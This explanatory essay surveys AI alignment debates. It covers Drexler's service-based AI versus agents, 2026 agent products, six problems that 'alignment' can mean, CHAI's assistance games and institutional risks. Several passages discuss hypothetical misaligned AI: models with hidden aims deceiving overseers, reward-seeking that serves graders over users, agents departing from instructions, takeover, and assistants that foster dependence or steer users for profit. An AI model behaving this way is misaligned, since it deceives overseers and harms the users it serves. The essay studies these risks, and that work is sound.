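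TJ's three criteria don't cover two of Ngo's arguments. He suspected that researchers would favour agents even if services worked equally well, because people tend to think in terms of individuals with goals. He also argued that safety researchers should concentrate on the larger danger, since cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes only 4.5. That is a reason to study unified agents even if services are the better design.

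### The economic criticisms in 2026

Companies now sell agents to the public, which provides some evidence about the claim that people will always have an economic incentive to build them. OpenAI's Dots are assistants within ChatGPT that can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative, using accounts the user connects (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Meta and the startup Instinct offer competing products. Elon Musk's Grok Bot had reached 800,000 paid weekly users by early November (Osmonbekov, *Grok Bot is growing fast*, 2026).

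This demand counts against Drexler's 2019 judgement that the practical incentives for building general agents were surprisingly weak. But Drexler was writing about agents that modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals, while OpenAI measures its assistants on jobs with a clear end, such as booking classes and ordering groceries. Sales also cannot show that a collection of services would have done those jobs worse.

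The evidence on efficiency is mixed. At launch in September, each Dot ran on GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's top model, and had its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). By November, the cost of such products was a serious problem. Wright's *Elon Musk Needs to Save Money on Grok* (2026) reported that Musk called the cost of serving Grok Bot "unsustainably high relative to revenue" and appeared to have tightened its weekly usage limit. Forlini's *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* (2026) raised the possibility that computing costs would end the push for personal agents.

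OpenAI then began sending different tasks to different models that use less computing power. It also released GPT-6.2 Sol, which by OpenAI's measure costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. In December, Forlini reported, the company extended Dots from its $100-a-month subscription to the $20 one. Dividing the work helped make the agent affordable, as Drexler would expect. But the work was divided largely between more and less expensive general models, rather than between specialized systems such as a translator and an accountant, so it only partly resembles CAIS.

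OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is even harder to assign to one side. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If they all ran the whole time, that is about 100 years of work for one agent. Critics of CAIS can point out that agents did the work, while its defenders can reply that no single agent did the job and that the task was bounded, since it ended with a proof that a computer could check. A proper test of the efficiency criticism would give the same computing budget to one integrated agent, a team of agents and a set of narrower services.

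Drexler believes that events have supported CAIS. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), he writes that systems with many components have become dominant and that so-called agentic workflows organise work on tasks without pursuing goals of their own. Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI (2026), credits him with foreseeing that powerful AI would first arrive as many interacting services. But if every agent with a task counts as a service, no product could count against CAIS. Ngo warned in 2019 that the idea of a service might become too fuzzy to use for more powerful AI, and Drexler himself wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

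Large teams of agents may be better understood as a merger of the two paradigms, like the hovercraft. They take general-purpose workers from one and the division of labour from the other. TJ's criteria still apply to such a team, but its designers can't assess it using only what they know about each member. Suppose an agent departs from its instructions in one run out of 10,000. Someone who uses a single agent may never see this happen. In a team of 10,000 whose members fail independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 63% each time the team runs. The designers also need to know what the other agents will do next.

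## Six problems called "alignment", and the role of institutions

People will want an AI to be "aligned" whichever design paradigm its developers choose. A 2024 essay from the AI Objectives Institute, which Peli Grietzer wrote from TJ's internal writings, divides the meaning of "aligned" into six problems, P1 to P6. The right-hand column below applies each problem to an invented job-search assistant.

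| Problem | What it means for a job-search assistant |
|---|---|
| P1: avoid a takeover by AI agents that start optimising for ends of their own | It doesn't gather money or access to pursue aims its users would reject |
| P2: make the AI's information processing or reasoning intelligible to people | A user can find out why it recommended one job over another |
| P3: make AI good at solving problems as the user or designer specifies them | It writes an accurate, persuasive letter for the job the user chose |
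| P4: enhance human agency and don't erode it | Users stay able to decide what work they want |
| P5: make advanced AI agents learn a human utility function | It learns how a user ranks pay, free time and everything else |
| P6: bring about good systemic and long-term outcomes | Hiring works better once everybody has such an assistant |

Some people use "the alignment problem" to mean just one of these six problems. A researcher who treats one as central assumes a good deal about how it relates to the other five, and Grietzer complains that the shared word hides those assumptions. For example, many machine-learning researchers count progress on task reliability (P3) as alignment work, while people worried about extinction dismiss it as ordinary product improvement labelled as safety. Grietzer wants both groups to say how they think task reliability affects the risk of takeover (P1).

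### A reliable assistant that still does harm

Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work and 100 employers have one vacancy each. Applicants used to send 10 applications each, so the average employer received 100. At three minutes per application, a recruiter could read them all in five hours. With the assistant, everybody applies for all 100 jobs. The letters are accurate and users get what they asked for, so the assistant succeeds at P3.

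But each employer now receives 1,000 applications, which would take 50 hours to read. Employers buy software to filter them, the assistants learn to write for the filter, and there are still only 100 jobs. Hiring may become worse for everyone (P6), yet any applicant who stops using the assistant would be at a disadvantage. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) writes more generally that many institutions are protected by the time and money a submission normally takes, and that AI can remove that protection.

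The assistant can also fail at P4, even with a single user. If it chooses the vacancies as well, the user may gradually stop asking what work they want, until they have no basis for rejecting its suggestions. They might be satisfied the whole time. Making the assistant more reliable would not help, and could make the problem worse by giving people more reason to depend on it.

### The Berkeley Model

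The Institute uses "Berkeley Model" for the view that AI safety comes down to P5. Grietzer traces it to work in the late 2010s at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. In this model, advanced AIs are either agents with a human utility function or agents motivated to take over or eliminate humanity, so teaching them human values is effectively both necessary to prevent a takeover and sufficient for a good future. Grietzer accepts that serious arguments about power-seeking support the model and that it no longer dominates technical research, but thinks it still shapes discussions of strategy.

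Grietzer first argues against "content indifference", the assumption that researchers can work out how to give an AI values without settling which values to give it, much as an engineer can build a car without knowing where the driver will go. Grietzer objects that some values may be easy to instil with one training method and nearly impossible to instil with another. "Keep the letter under 300 words" is easy to train because a program can count words. "Don't make the user dependent on you" is much harder, because a person rating a single letter can't see a dependence that builds up over three years.

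Großmann cites researchers who removed gender stereotypes from a program's word associations in 2016. They cut the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", so their technical procedure included a judgement about which associations do harm. Such cases show that the separation is incomplete, but it can still be useful, because a method that made AI follow any clear instruction would serve people with very different values.

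Grietzer next criticizes the "value-learning bottleneck", the assumption that the main difficulty is teaching AI what people value. People are considerate to their friends without knowing everything those friends care about, Grietzer points out, so complete knowledge of someone's values may not be necessary. It isn't sufficient either, because an AI could understand human values without caring about them, much as a con artist understands a victim's hopes. The point about caring is persuasive, though a defender of the assumption could say that "learning" a utility function always meant adopting it. The comparison with friends is less convincing for powerful AI, because a friend who misjudges what someone wants can usually do only limited damage.

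Grietzer also objects that the model gives an AI a single layer of goals. The job-search assistant is an everyday example of collective agency, because its behaviour depends on a language model, further training, the company's instructions, the interface and the habits of its users. A test of whether the language model can predict moral judgements would not reveal that the whole product steers people towards employers who pay for placement.

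"Context independence" is the assumption that one can ignore the society in which people build and use AI. Großmann reports an experiment by Shen and colleagues that counts against it. They formed organisations of agents from models trained to follow Claude's constitution, the written principles that Anthropic gives its AI. The organisations met business goals better than single agents did, but their solutions followed the ethical principles less well. Großmann cautions that nobody had shown the individual agents to be perfectly aligned. Still, the result suggests that developers who test only single agents may miss ethical problems in the teams they sell.

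### Whether the label is fair to CHAI

CHAI is known for assistance games, in which a machine helps a person without being certain what that person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published a version in 2016 called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In it, the person and the machine share one reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the machine has to learn this from the person's behaviour.

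An invented example shows why uncertainty can make a machine safer. An AI assistant that can accept a job offer on a user's behalf thinks there is a 70% chance that the job is worth 10 to the user and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Accepting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the assistant asks first, the user will turn down a bad job, so the expected value rises to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The assistant therefore has a reason to let the user stop it, which it would lose if it were certain that the job was good. This reason also depends on the user's judgment. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking has an expected value of 7 − 10*e*, so the assistant does better by not asking once *e* exceeds 0.3.

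So CHAI's approach does not require an AI to finish learning a utility function before it is safe. Its ideal machine is rather like Grietzer's considerate friend. Some researchers in this line of work also considered society. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued that human contracts can leave things out because law and culture fill the gaps, and that AI should learn to use law and culture in the same way.

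The label has some basis, however, because assistance games still assume that a person has a reward function for the machine to maximise. Großmann objects that behaviour is incomplete evidence of what people value. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that even preferences represent human values only in part. They presented an early version of the paper at a PIBBSS retreat in 2023 and thank TJ for conversations that informed it.

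"Berkeley Model" is therefore a reasonable name for a simplified view that grew out of CHAI's work, but it doesn't describe the work itself well. One reader on the forum LessWrong suspected that the essay had attacked a straw man, and when somebody asked what the essay got wrong, CHAI's use of uncertainty would have been a good answer.

### Why institutions matter

Peter Eckersley, the Institute's founder, worried that markets favour powerful profit-maximising AI that harms the public good. He saw this as an extension of the damage that market failures and badly directed corporations already do. He also distrusted single objectives, and in a 2018 paper he used impossibility results from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, to argue that no one objective can meet every reasonable requirement. He suggested giving machines uncertain objectives instead,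 which puts him closer to CHAI than the Institute's label implies.

After Eckersley's death, the Institute added other forces to his account of the market, including bureaucracy, political conflict, ideology and reputation. Suppose the assistant's vendor charges for each application, and a public employment office reports the number of applications as evidence of success. Both want more applications, regardless of the effect on hiring, and a better language model would not change their incentives. The vendor's incentives would change if its fee depended on whether the user was still in the job a year later.

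The Institute concludes that technical safety and institutional reform are both necessary. A corporation needs at least minimal control over an AI to use it for profit, so the technical problem remains. But without better institutions, controllable AI may amplify existing injustices. Grietzer warns against looking only at current harms, because research that helps AI understand social situations could make it better at manipulation.

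*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) makes this view more precise. Misalignment can arise from a system's objectives, from gaps in information, or from conflicts among the people it affects. The job-search assistant may have the wrong objective if it counts applications. Its users may lack the information to tell why it picks certain jobs. Even if its makers fixed both problems, applicants, employers and the vendor would still want different things. LaCroix therefore asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up for it, and wants institutions through which affected people can contest the answer.

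"Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Nora Ammann and others, connects the loss of human agency (P4) with bad systemic outcomes (P6). One of its authors explains in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that AIs might be aligned with institutions such as companies, which care about profit and not fundamentally about people. Companies and governments now serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers and taxpayers. If AI takes over more of those roles, people lose some leverage and find it harder to correct the institutions later. This could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

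The argument depends on institutions failing to adapt, since voters could respond with new laws while they still had influence. Großmann accepts the related view that AI is a normal technology whose effects people and institutions will mediate, but he argues that institutions also change in response to AI, and that these changes can create new risks.

Grietzer and TJ proposed the capabilities approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum as an alternative to a collective utility function. Under this approach, how well people are doing depends on what they are really able to do and be. It therefore matters whether a user could still find a job without the assistant, which a satisfaction survey might miss. The approach is less helpful when capabilities conflict, for instance if the assistant gives someone access to more jobs but weakens their ability to judge those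 jobs. People also have to agree on which capabilities count. Nussbaum drew up a list, while Sen preferred to leave the choice to public discussion.

The essay promised to develop the idea in a second post, which seems never to have appeared. TJ's forum profile lists no such post.

### Objections to dividing up the word

One LessWrong reader defended "alignment" as a useful broad label, like "ethics", which covers both rules for organ donation and the question of whether moral claims can be true. A defender of the essay agreed that the whole family of problems could use a name, but replied that people use "alignment" for different problems within it and talk past each other. As evidence, the defender cited a machine-learning workshop that used the word mostly to mean task reliability.

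Another reader preferred more precise existing terms, such as "interpretability" for P2 and "value alignment" for P5. Such terms work less well for the problems that most concern the Institute. The reader knew of no good term for P6 and would have made P4 part of it. For P1 the reader liked the deliberately clumsy "AInotkilleveryoneism", but someone else objected that it would make journalists and policymakers take the danger less seriously.

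TJ, posting as particlemania, was also asked how P1 differs from P4, since an AI takeover would also end human agency. TJ answered that the six problems are rough divisions between research tastes. Someone could work on P1 without thinking much about P4 by calling for a near-total halt to AI, or by trying to build a benevolent AI that keeps people happy but leaves them no autonomy. TJ added that people drawn to P4 often study how humans and AI interact, and may neglect emergent agency even though their project depends on it.

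*AI Alignment as a Thought-Terminating Cliche* (2026) complains that when someone asks what would become of democracy under superintelligent AI, enthusiasts can reply that a truly aligned AI would protect it. Any bad outcome would then be a failure of alignment, so no outcome could count against their claim. Separating the six problems lets a critic answer that TJ's benevolent AI might satisfy P1 but would fail P4. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) describes a similar evasion by experts, who can let the public hear a promise of moral harmony, then retreat to a narrow technical meaning when challenged.

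### From different problems to competing ones

TJ returned to the subject in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning that calls the earlier essay an informal precursor. TJ and Rory Svarc contributed equally. The paper discusses three ideals: task reliability, which matches P3; "social judiciousness", meaning that AI should not create or worsen harmful social trends, which is close to P6; and takeover avoidance, which matches P1.

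The new claim is that these ideals can compete. Training a model to make fewer false statements is good for social judiciousness because the model spreads less misinformation. But if the training also improves the model's understanding of its own situation, a model with hidden aims could deceive its overseers more effectively. TJ and colleagues find a similar conflict within efforts to prevent gradual disempowerment. An AI that contradicts users more often may free them from false beliefs, but it also gives its developer more power over what they believe.

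They conclude that no single ideal can unify all three, because an intervention can advance one and set back another. This does not follow, because "health" covers both the heart and the kidneys even though a drug can help one and harm the other. They also ask researchers to state what they are aligning and with what. That advice is still sound, since a doctor needs to know which organ a drug will harm. They note that the European Union's AI Act mentions alignment with human intent without separating the kinds of audit this might require. For example, an audit for demographic bias would reveal little about whether a model could copy itself to other computers.

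Answering Grietzer's question about whether progress on P3 brings progress on P1 also requires experiments. One could advance without the other if models are reward-seeking, meaning that they pursue whatever their grader rewards, even when their users want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tries to measure this tendency, and some of its experiments pit task completion against honesty.

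Ordinary tests of reliability could miss reward-seeking. When the grader rewards the correct answer that the user wants, a model that serves the user and a model that serves the grader will behave alike, so a rising score can't distinguish them. A model could therefore improve at its tasks without becoming more loyal to the people it works for. Finding reward-seeking in a model would still not settle the question about takeover, because a model can seek a grader's approval without seeking power. TJ and colleagues propose testing the link more directly by measuring how often training that reduces false statements also improves the abilities a model would need to scheme against its overseers.
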